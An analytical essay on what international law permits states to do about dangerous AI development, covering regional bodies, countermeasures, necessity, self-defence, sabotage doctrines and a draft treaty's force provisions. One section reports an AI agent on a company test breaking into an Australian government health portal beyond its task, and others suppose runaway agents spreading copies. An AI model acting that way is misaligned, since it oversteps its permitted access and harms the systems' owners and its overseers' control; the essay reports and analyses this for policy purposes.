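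In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo called NATO's bombing "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it justified because diplomacy had failed and because it freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. Most international lawyers agree that it was illegal. Bruno Simma, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought that NATO had broken the law but only narrowly. Several NATO governments insisted that Kosovo should not become a precedent, perhaps because they foresaw that other states might cite it.

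The commission's moral defence does not depend on NATO having any special authority. If the oppression in Kosovo justified the bombing, it would have justified the same bombing by any group of states able to carry it out. NATO's decision was evidence that 19 governments shared that judgment, but it did not give them a permission they would otherwise have lacked. For AI, Kosovo is therefore a better guide to when breaking the law might be excusable than to who may authorise intervention.

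NATO could point to burned villages and failed peace talks, which is stronger evidence than governments would usually have about a training run. The bombing was meant to stop such violence, but Serbian forces expelled more than 800,000 people from Kosovo while it went on. A strike on a data centre could also backfire if the host state moved the model to a secret site and removed the safeguards that slowed its development.

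Hakimi argues in *To Condone or Condemn* that two legal systems operate side by side in these cases. Governments publicly insist that Article 53 has no exceptions, but they quietly tolerate some breaches, depending on the interests at stake, why the Council did not authorise the action and what kind of organisation is acting. Hakimi argues that this should continue as long as the Council remains ineffective.

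She describes Liberia well, but her second system would be a poor basis for action on AI. Governments that will not admit to an exception cannot publish its conditions, so people harmed by an intervention have no standard to hold those governments to. Nor could those governments meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of public reasons. Quiet tolerance also depends on powerful states not objecting, and the United States would object to an attack on one of its leading companies.

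### What the regional AI mandates cover

The AU has put AI on its security agenda but has not given itself any special powers over developers. Its Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI in April 2026. *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's foreign minister urged members to build on the AU's AI strategy and support a new advisory group on AI, peace and security. *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the AU later called on countries to include AI threats in their plans on women, peace and security. These initiatives are advice to governments. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and data protection binds the states that have ratified it, but leaves enforcement to their national authorities.

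The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a body more specific to AI safety but even less authority. In October 2025 its leaders adopted a declaration creating an AI Safety Network to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. Nine months later, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish it formally by the end of the year (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

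ASEAN makes binding agreements when its members want them. At their November 2026 summit they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*. It will set common rules in areas including digital trade and data protection, and provides for cooperation on AI. But Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, said in September that members would negotiate the specific programmes only after the agreement took effect. He added that ASEAN's AI agreements usually concern economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers (SunStar, *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reported that the leaders' other AI text at the summit, on small businesses, encouraged voluntary governance frameworks under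 national law.

ASEAN's AI guidelines are voluntary, and the usual explanation is its commitment to consensus and non-interference. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues that members should nevertheless consider a binding AI agreement, because the voluntary guidelines have led to uneven oversight. Even a binding agreement would not let ASEAN intervene in a member state unless the members also relaxed that commitment.

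The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but not national defence. Each state chooses how to address the risks from other companies. States must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but the decision remains theirs. The conference of member states can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot order a developer to stop. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but the United States is not bound to carry it out unless it ratifies it.

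The Council of Europe's stronger instrument is the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind its members. In 2004 the Court held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip because officials knew of the danger and failed to act. People in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could make the same argument if their government ignored a known danger from an AI laboratory. The Court can also order interim measures when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm.

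An order from the European Court of Human Rights would require the British government to protect people, but it would not permit other states to intervene. Foreigners living abroad would struggle to get a hearing, since in 2024 the Court refused to let Portuguese applicants sue 32 other countries over climate change. The Court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, mainly concerns how members develop and use AI for defence. It includes principles such as lawfulness and reliability but gives NATO no authority over commercial developers. NATO members could still authorise a joint military response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack using AI agents, since they declared in 2021 that cyberattacks might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. The legal basis would be self-defence, a right that states have with or without a NATO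 decision. NATO works by consensus, so the United States could block any action against an American company.

### Members, companies and outside states

A regional organisation has the most authority over its own members. The AU suspended Guinea-Bissau within two days of a military takeover in November 2025 and needed nobody's permission. Sanctions are also easier to justify against members. *Countermeasures and Sanctions* discusses ECOWAS's 2005 sanctions against Togo, which aimed to reverse an unconstitutional seizure of power. White thinks they were arguably lawful because Togo had joined a treaty that allowed them. *The Law of Economic Sanctions* lists some sanctions by regional organisations against their own members among the accepted exceptions to a general prohibition.

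Regional authority to intervene could be useful for AI because developers can run their systems outside their home countries. Malaysia, for example, hosts large data centres that serve foreign companies. If a dangerous system were running in one of them, Malaysia's neighbours could press its government to switch the system off without having to confront the developer's home government. Malaysia could do so under its own laws, but if it refused, ASEAN has no ready procedure for making it comply.

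The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, which has 21 member states, is one of the few regional organisations outside the EU that can give orders directly to companies. Its competition commission can investigate and fine companies, and enforces consumer protection rules. The commission might be able to act against a developer that misled customers about a model's safety, but it was not designed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

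Other organisations must persuade their members to adopt the same national measure. The African Union (AU) cannot ban a model throughout Africa, but its 55 members could agree that their ministries would buy only models that outside experts had tested. Each government would be using its own power as a customer, and the AU would help mainly by making it harder for a developer to play one government off against another.

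A state outside a regional organisation has no obligations under its rules. Force against that state requires the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, however many of the organisation's members vote for it. According to White, a regional organisation that imposes otherwise unlawful sanctions on an outside state must show that the state has breached a rule of the international community, not merely a regional one. An ASEAN requirement for AI safety tests therefore could not justify such sanctions against the United States, even if every ASEAN member had ratified it.

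The EU has acted against non-member states without the Council's approval when it thought they had broken such rules, for example over human rights in Zimbabwe and Russia's aggression against Ukraine. White sees a strong argument for such action when the Council is deadlocked, although lawyers still dispute it. He advises governments that want to go beyond ordinary countermeasures to seek approval from a regional organisation, and preferably from the UN as well. He argues that having to convince others helps keep states from acting purely out of self-interest.

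Seeking regional approval is good advice for governments worried about their legitimacy, but a regional vote cannot bind a non-member state to a new rule. Hosting a reckless AI developer does not clearly breach any existing duty owed to the world at large. If the host state has broken no existing rule, the organisation's members have only the rights that each would have alone.

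## What may states do without anyone's authorisation?

A state may act without authorisation if it breaks none of its international obligations, or if it has a legal excuse for breaking one. The excuses most relevant to dangerous AI are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. The conditions for self-defence come mainly from Article 51 of the UN Charter, and those for countermeasures and necessity come from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as statements of customary law, which binds every state.

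### The break-in at the Medicare portal

An intrusion in Australia in 2026 is a real test case for these rules. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for one of the company's internal tests. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

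OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon. Officials rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, the day Altman addressed the Security Council. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

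### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. The International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A government may take such steps for any motive and without showing that the other state did anything wrong, as long as it has not promised to refrain from them.

Retorsion covers much of the milder corrective action. Australia could have summoned the American ambassador or told its ministries to stop using OpenAI's products. A country that makes chips could refuse export licences for sales to a reckless developer. But treaties limit these options. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States opens much of its government purchasing to American suppliers, so Australia might have to rely on the agreement's essential security exception to exclude OpenAI.

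World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain similar exceptions, which apply only in war, in another "emergency in international relations", or to a few special subjects such as nuclear materials. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and it took the term to mean situations such as armed conflict or a serious international crisis. The United States insists that each government decides this for itself. A ban on a model after an incident as mild as the Medicare break-in would probably fail the panel's test, though Australia might still justify it under the separate exceptions for privacy, safety and public order.

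Retorsion is available to every state, but it works only for those that have something the host state or the developer wants.

### Countermeasures

A state takes a countermeasure when it deliberately breaks an obligation towards another state to make that state stop breaking one of its own. In 1978 France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a smaller plane in London on flights to Paris, and the United States moved to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the two countries' aviation agreement and that the American response was lawful.

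The International Law Commission's articles and commentary set these conditions:

1. Prior breach. The target state must already have committed an internationally wrongful act against the state that responds.
2. Purpose. The response must aim to end the breach or obtain reparation. It may not be a punishment.
3. Target. The response must be directed at the responsible state. It may hurt companies and other countries indirectly, but it does not excuse breaking obligations owed to those other countries.
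4. Means. The response may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights, breach the inviolability of diplomats, or override a peremptory norm, which is one of the few rules that states may never set aside.
5. Proportion. The response must be commensurate with the injury.
6. Procedure. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must suspend the countermeasure once the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides has the case.
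7. Duration. The response must be limited to the period of non-compliance and, as far as possible, reversible.

The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality test in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river for its own use. The Court held that Hungary had breached the treaty governing the project, but that the diversion was a disproportionate response.

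The International Law Commission warns that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it misjudges the facts or the law, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful, even if it acted in good faith. The risk is greater with AI because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

Countermeasures are also of little use against a danger that has not yet caused harm. Under Article 14 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that fears a foreign training run would have to identify another duty that the host state had already broken, such as a duty to consult its neighbours. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken such a duty by approving pulp mills on a shared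 river without first properly informing Argentina. But that duty came from a treaty between the two countries, and no comparable treaty covers training runs.

### Was the United States responsible for the agent?

OpenAI is a private company, so its conduct counts as conduct of the United States only in a few situations. Article 4 of the Commission's articles covers organs of the state, and Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own.

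None of these fits the Medicare break-in. The agent was doing a research task for a company, and nothing published suggests that US officials asked for the break-in. Government contracts or subsidies for data centres would not change this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. To adopt conduct as its own, a state must also do more than stay silent. Iran became responsible for the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran after its leaders endorsed the occupation and kept the hostages.

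Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* also concludes that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. They would be attributable to the United States if an American military or intelligence agency had been running the agent. The agency could hardly escape responsibility by saying the software had exceeded its instructions, since that excuse is not available for human officials under Article 7.

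Australia's better argument is that the United States failed to control a danger on its own territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. The standard is due diligence, which means that a state has to make reasonable efforts to prevent the harm but does not have to succeed.

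Governments disagree about whether this duty extends to computer intrusions. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does. Britain and Israel doubt that it is binding, and the United States has not accepted that it is. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including an American, included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. Just Security's article says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents, and that qualification is fair given this disagreement.

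Even if the duty applies, Australia would have trouble proving a breach. OpenAI itself found the break-in only in August, and there is no public evidence that US officials knew of it in June. The duty probably covers only serious harm, and Australia's own officials rated the impact as low.

Australia could reply that due diligence also means having suitable laws and supervising risky industries before anything goes wrong. The United States had let OpenAI run agents with weaker safeguards on the open internet and decide for itself whether to tell the victims. But Australia didn't require companies to notify victims either, so it would be awkward for it to argue that any careful state would have had such a law. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator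 after OpenAI breach*.

The United States probably did not break international law in June 2026, but it would have a weaker defence next time. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the US government could no longer call such break-ins unforeseeable. If an American company's AI agent disabled an Australian hospital in 2027 and the US government had still done nothing to prevent it, Australia would have a much stronger claim.

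### May other states act for the victim?

Suppose the hospital is in Malawi, which has little it could withhold from the United States. It is unsettled whether the EU or Japan could take countermeasures on Malawi's behalf. The International Law Commission called such cases "controversial" and the practice "embryonic". When a state breaks an obligation owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, the Commission's Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures", but it does not define which measures are lawful.

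State practice has grown since 2001. Many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves in 2022, though few explained which legal excuse they were using. Estonia's president said in 2019 that states not directly injured by a cyber operation may use countermeasures to support one that is. France rejected that view the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to support it.

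The case for allowing such help is that weak countries can do little with a right of self-help on their own, and the case against is that it would give powerful countries more opportunities to break their obligations. The Commission was already worried that inequality between states made countermeasures easy to abuse. A sensible compromise would be to allow such help only at the injured state's request and within the limits that would apply to that state. Even this would help with AI only if the host state had already broken a rule.

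In the meantime, Japan has the safer option of giving Malawi evidence and engineers for a lawful countermeasure. Under Article 16, helping another state is wrongful only if the act it helps with is wrongful. Japan may also take its own measures of retorsion.

### Necessity

Necessity is the only one of these excuses that clearly works when no state is to blame. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation excludes the plea.

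The oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. As with a runaway AI system, the danger came from private property that its owner could no longer control. But a server, unlike the wreck, is nearly always in some state's territory.

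Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened its environment and drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest and that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain to occur. But it rejected the plea because the peril Hungary feared was too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to respond. A government that pleaded necessity to justify stopping a foreign training run would probably lose for the same reasons, because experts disagree about whether a catastrophe would follow.

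The case for necessity is stronger when a system is already spreading, for example if copies of an agent were shutting down Australian hospitals from servers in three countries whose governments could not disconnect them in time. Germany and the Netherlands have said that necessity can justify a response to a cyber operation even when nobody knows who is behind it, so Australia could argue that it may disable the copies remotely. It would lose the argument if one of the three governments had offered to disconnect the copies within the hour, or if the same servers ran hospitals in the country hosting them. Article 27 leaves open whether Australia would owe compensation for the damage it caused.

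Necessity cannot excuse bombing the servers, because under Article 26 none of the Commission's excuses covers the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Some lawyers think a very small use of force might fall outside that norm, but a missile strike on another country's data centre would be too large to qualify.

### What Australia could have done, and what it did

By the time Australia learned of the break-in, the agent had been gone for almost three months. Australia faced no imminent peril to support a plea of necessity, and the United States had probably committed no breach that would justify countermeasures. Australia therefore had no excuse for interfering with OpenAI's computers in the United States. It could protest, use retorsion, regulate its own market and apply its criminal law.

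A formal note asking Washington to investigate would have been a useful step. Due diligence depends on what a government knows, so the note would have made it harder for the US government to claim it didn't know about the risk after a second incident. Albanese's complaint to Altman does not have that effect.

Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. As under the American hacking law, prosecutors would probably struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported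 a crime. It also says that the agent broke no existing law, which the government has not confirmed. When journalists asked Albanese whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to meet safety standards, refusing independent checks of their models or not reporting incidents quickly. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Under such an offence, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company meant to break into anything. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue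 that they did not know the computer was dangerous.

The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the review reached its conclusions.

Australia thus responded to a foreign developer's conduct by giving itself more power at home. Reporting rules may be the most valuable part, because a state cannot use any of its rights over an intrusion it does not know about. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

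### Self-defence and imminence

Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Deadlock in the Council therefore does not remove the right. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately, and customary law requires its force to be necessary and proportionate.

The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Many governments accept that a cyber operation could qualify if it killed people or destroyed property on the scale of a conventional attack, but the Medicare agent did not cause harm near that scale.

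It is also unclear whether an accident can be an armed attack. In a 2003 case about damage to ships in the Persian Gulf, the Court gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed specifically at American ships. An escaped AI agent that crashes a power grid while pursuing a harmless task is not aiming at anyone. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments have accepted self-defence against armed groups abroad, and the United States claims a right to use force where the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop such a group. That claim is disputed, and applying it to software that nobody directs would extend it further.

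Many governments also accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The American and British governments now interpret imminence more loosely and ask, among other things, whether the defender will get another chance to act. This looser test suits AI better, but it still requires that someone be preparing an attack.

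Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, apply these rules to China in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so it gives no ground for countermeasures. This seems right, since building a capability is different from using it. The same reasoning applies to American laboratories. Some proposed treaties would define certain AI development as an armed attack, but existing law does not.

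### Sabotage below the level of force

Corn and Jensen nevertheless think that the United States could lawfully carry out some sabotage, such as interfering with the data that Chinese developers use to train AI. They argue that most such operations would not amount to force. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did amount to force, but no state has publicly said so.

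The next obstacle is the ban on intervention, which applies when one state coerces another over matters that the other may decide freely. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the intended outcome. Sabotage might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a decision that belongs to China, but more limited sabotage might not be. They find no rule against sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage, though they say they are not recommending sabotage.

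Corn and Jensen's argument leaves out a rule that many governments recognise. France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, hold that a sufficiently harmful intrusion into computers on a state's territory violates its sovereignty, whether or not it is coercive. Britain denies that such a separate rule exists, but more of the governments that have published a position agree with France than with Britain. If France's view is right, much of the sabotage Corn and Jensen have in mind would need an excuse after all.

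Sabotage is also less likely to pass the intervention test the more effective it is. Delaying a laboratory by a week is a nuisance, but stopping a national AI programme takes away the government's decision to have one. If the argument for such sabotage is sound, China can also use it to justify sabotaging OpenAI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes much further. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will disable the project, covertly if possible or otherwise by attacking data centres. They want governments to make this threat clear enough to deter such bids, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They regard such sabotage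 as self-defence, because a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.

Researchers at the American think tank RAND objected that the policy is coercive. Under it, a state threatens to strike first unless a rival stops building something on the rival's own territory, whereas in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate if attacked.

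The RAND objection is legally stronger. Article 51 permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Threats of milder sabotage conflict with the ban on intervention. Corn and Jensen's argument does not resolve this conflict, because it works best for quiet interference without demands, while deterrence works only if the rival knows what it must stop doing.

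In the same 1996 opinion, the Court declined to say whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its very survival is at stake. Hendrycks and his co-authors could cite this, but the Court was discussing extreme cases of self-defence, and its uncertainty did not remove the need for an armed attack. They could also argue, plausibly, that frightened governments will act whatever the law says, but that would not make the action lawful.

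### Osirak and Iran

Governments have responded to preventive force before, when other states bombed nuclear sites. Israel told the Security Council in 1981 that it had destroyed the Osirak reactor in self-defence, because Iraq intended to use it to make nuclear weapons. The Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to call the raid a clear violation of the Charter, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. Britain's ambassador echoed Webster's test, saying that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. In the same resolution, the Council affirmed the right of every state to "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, which a host state could quote in defence of its AI laboratories.

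Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and some lawyers see their silence as a sign of growing tolerance of such strikes. But Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, so at the time it had made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The day before Israel's attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

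Reactions were more divided than in 1981. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia and China condemned the strikes, and the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Iran, called them a violation of international law. French President Emmanuel Macron said that the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Council condemned nobody, which is unsurprising because the United States could veto any resolution against itself.

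Much of the difference from 1981 is that the United States had become one of the attackers. Few governments defended a general right to destroy a dangerous capability before an attack is imminent. Even the United States based its claim on defending Israel, which Iran had twice attacked with large numbers of missiles in 2024. States may face few penalties for using preventive force against an unpopular target, but most governments still do not accept that they have a right to use it.

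Israel and the United States could cite inspectors' findings, Iran's breaches of its obligations and a record of missile attacks. A government that bombed a data centre to stop a training run would probably have none of these. It would have to persuade other states that a company training a model was about to commit an armed attack.

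## Could a new treaty among willing states create an authorising body?

Governments that want an institution with power over dangerous AI can create one by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up an international body in the 1990s whose inspectors can enter factories in member states. A treaty on AI could give a new body similar authority over the states that join, but the states that host the developers may stay out.

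Two detailed proposals from late 2025 take opposite approaches to this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that begins with the United States and China. Other researchers published a plan for middle powers to begin without either country. Both proposals aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which MIRI's draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They are written for governments that take that danger very seriously, which most governments so far do not.

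### What a treaty can do to a state that has not joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly in writing (Article 35). India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 1998 nuclear tests did not breach that treaty. A treaty rule can become customary law, but this usually takes years of practice, and a state that has objected consistently from the start is generally exempt. The United States has objected to global control of AI since 2025.

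Members also cannot use a treaty to give one another new rights against an outsider. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The US government let the ship continue because it found no clear legal authority to seize the cargo. It later signed agreements in which countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many of the world's ships are registered, consented to let American officers board suspicious vessels.

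Members can, however, agree on how to treat outsiders, provided they act within their own legal rights. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to stop buying ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and the prospect of losing that trade is often cited as one reason almost every country joined. Members of an AI coalition could likewise refuse to sell chips to outsiders or to let outsiders' AI services into their markets. They would still have to respect their existing trade agreements. Germany, for example, cannot cancel its World Trade Organization obligations to the United States by signing a treaty with Brazil, so it would have to rely on the exceptions in the organization's rules to justify any restrictions that break those obligations.

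The UN Charter sets a further limit because obligations under it prevail over those under other treaties. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is also void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention. A coalition therefore cannot authorise force that the Charter forbids, but it can create a body that inspects its members' laboratories and orders them to halt a training run. The members gain no new rights against outsiders, although they can use their existing rights together.

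### MIRI's draft: a council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Members would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's frontier threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and would have been illegal. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Developers could continue training existing models, but only up to $10^{23}$ operations.

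To enforce these limits, members would have to move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16 of them would take about two years at full speed to reach $10^{24}$ operations. They could reach $10^{22}$ in about a week, so the chip rule blocks large secret runs much better than small ones.

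Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take $10^{24}$ a little over four years from now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or AI more capable in general. This is its most intrusive provision, but without it the members would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers.

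An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It could admit more members and invite other governments to take part in its debates but not vote. Each Council member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would track chips and monitor training. The head of that staff could change the training limits alone if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a monitored run in any member country would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

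The evidence would come from members' declarations, inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence services. A member that suspects another may ask for an explanation, which is due within five days, and then take the matter to the Council. The Council may order an inspection, and the suspected member must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

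All of this depends on consensus, and the draft does not make a Council member step aside when its own laboratories are under suspicion. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, an inspection would go ahead unless both governments objected. Adopting that rule would be a simple and worthwhile correction.

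MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto like the one in the Security Council, though these are the two countries most likely to have dangerous AI systems on their territory. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small council can act quickly. They are probably right about the first point. But once both governments had agreed to stop developing such systems, most of the deadlock would be over before the new body first met. The body would then be useful for checking that both complied and for stopping everyone else.

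Two governments could change the treaty's limits, and other states would have little say. Ordinary members would have to follow those limits, and non-members would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, during which the Council could act to ensure that the departing member did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

### Article XII and the place of force

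Article XII of MIRI's draft covers what it calls "Protective Actions". Its main provisions are these:

1. Trigger. There is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is carrying out activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence, or imminently intends to.
2. Decision. Any member state may act. It does not need a vote of the Executive Council.
3. Earlier steps. Force and sabotage are a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", members first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
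4. Measures. Members may sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chips, disable facilities, or destroy hardware by military action.
5. Limits. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not use the action to annex territory, change a government or extract resources.
6. Publicity. The acting state publishes its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
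7. Immunity. Other members may not retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, or treat it as aggression.
8. Review. The Council examines each action afterwards and may penalise a member whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

Both Council members must agree before inspectors can enter a suspicious data centre, but a single ordinary member can decide to bomb it. The Council therefore reviews the use of force but does not authorise it. Its review is also weak in the most important cases, because a finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's own vote.

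The trigger is broader than it looks, because under Article II anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's limits without approval is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A company in a non-member country that repeated DeepSeek-R1's training run would fall under that assumption, although people have used the original since early 2025 without catastrophe. Bombing the company would hardly be necessary or proportionate, so the draft's own limits on force should prevent it, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether the attack met them.

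Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because a written rule can contain safeguards. The point about safeguards is a good one, since a government that had to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping would be easier to hold to account than one that sabotaged a laboratory in secret.

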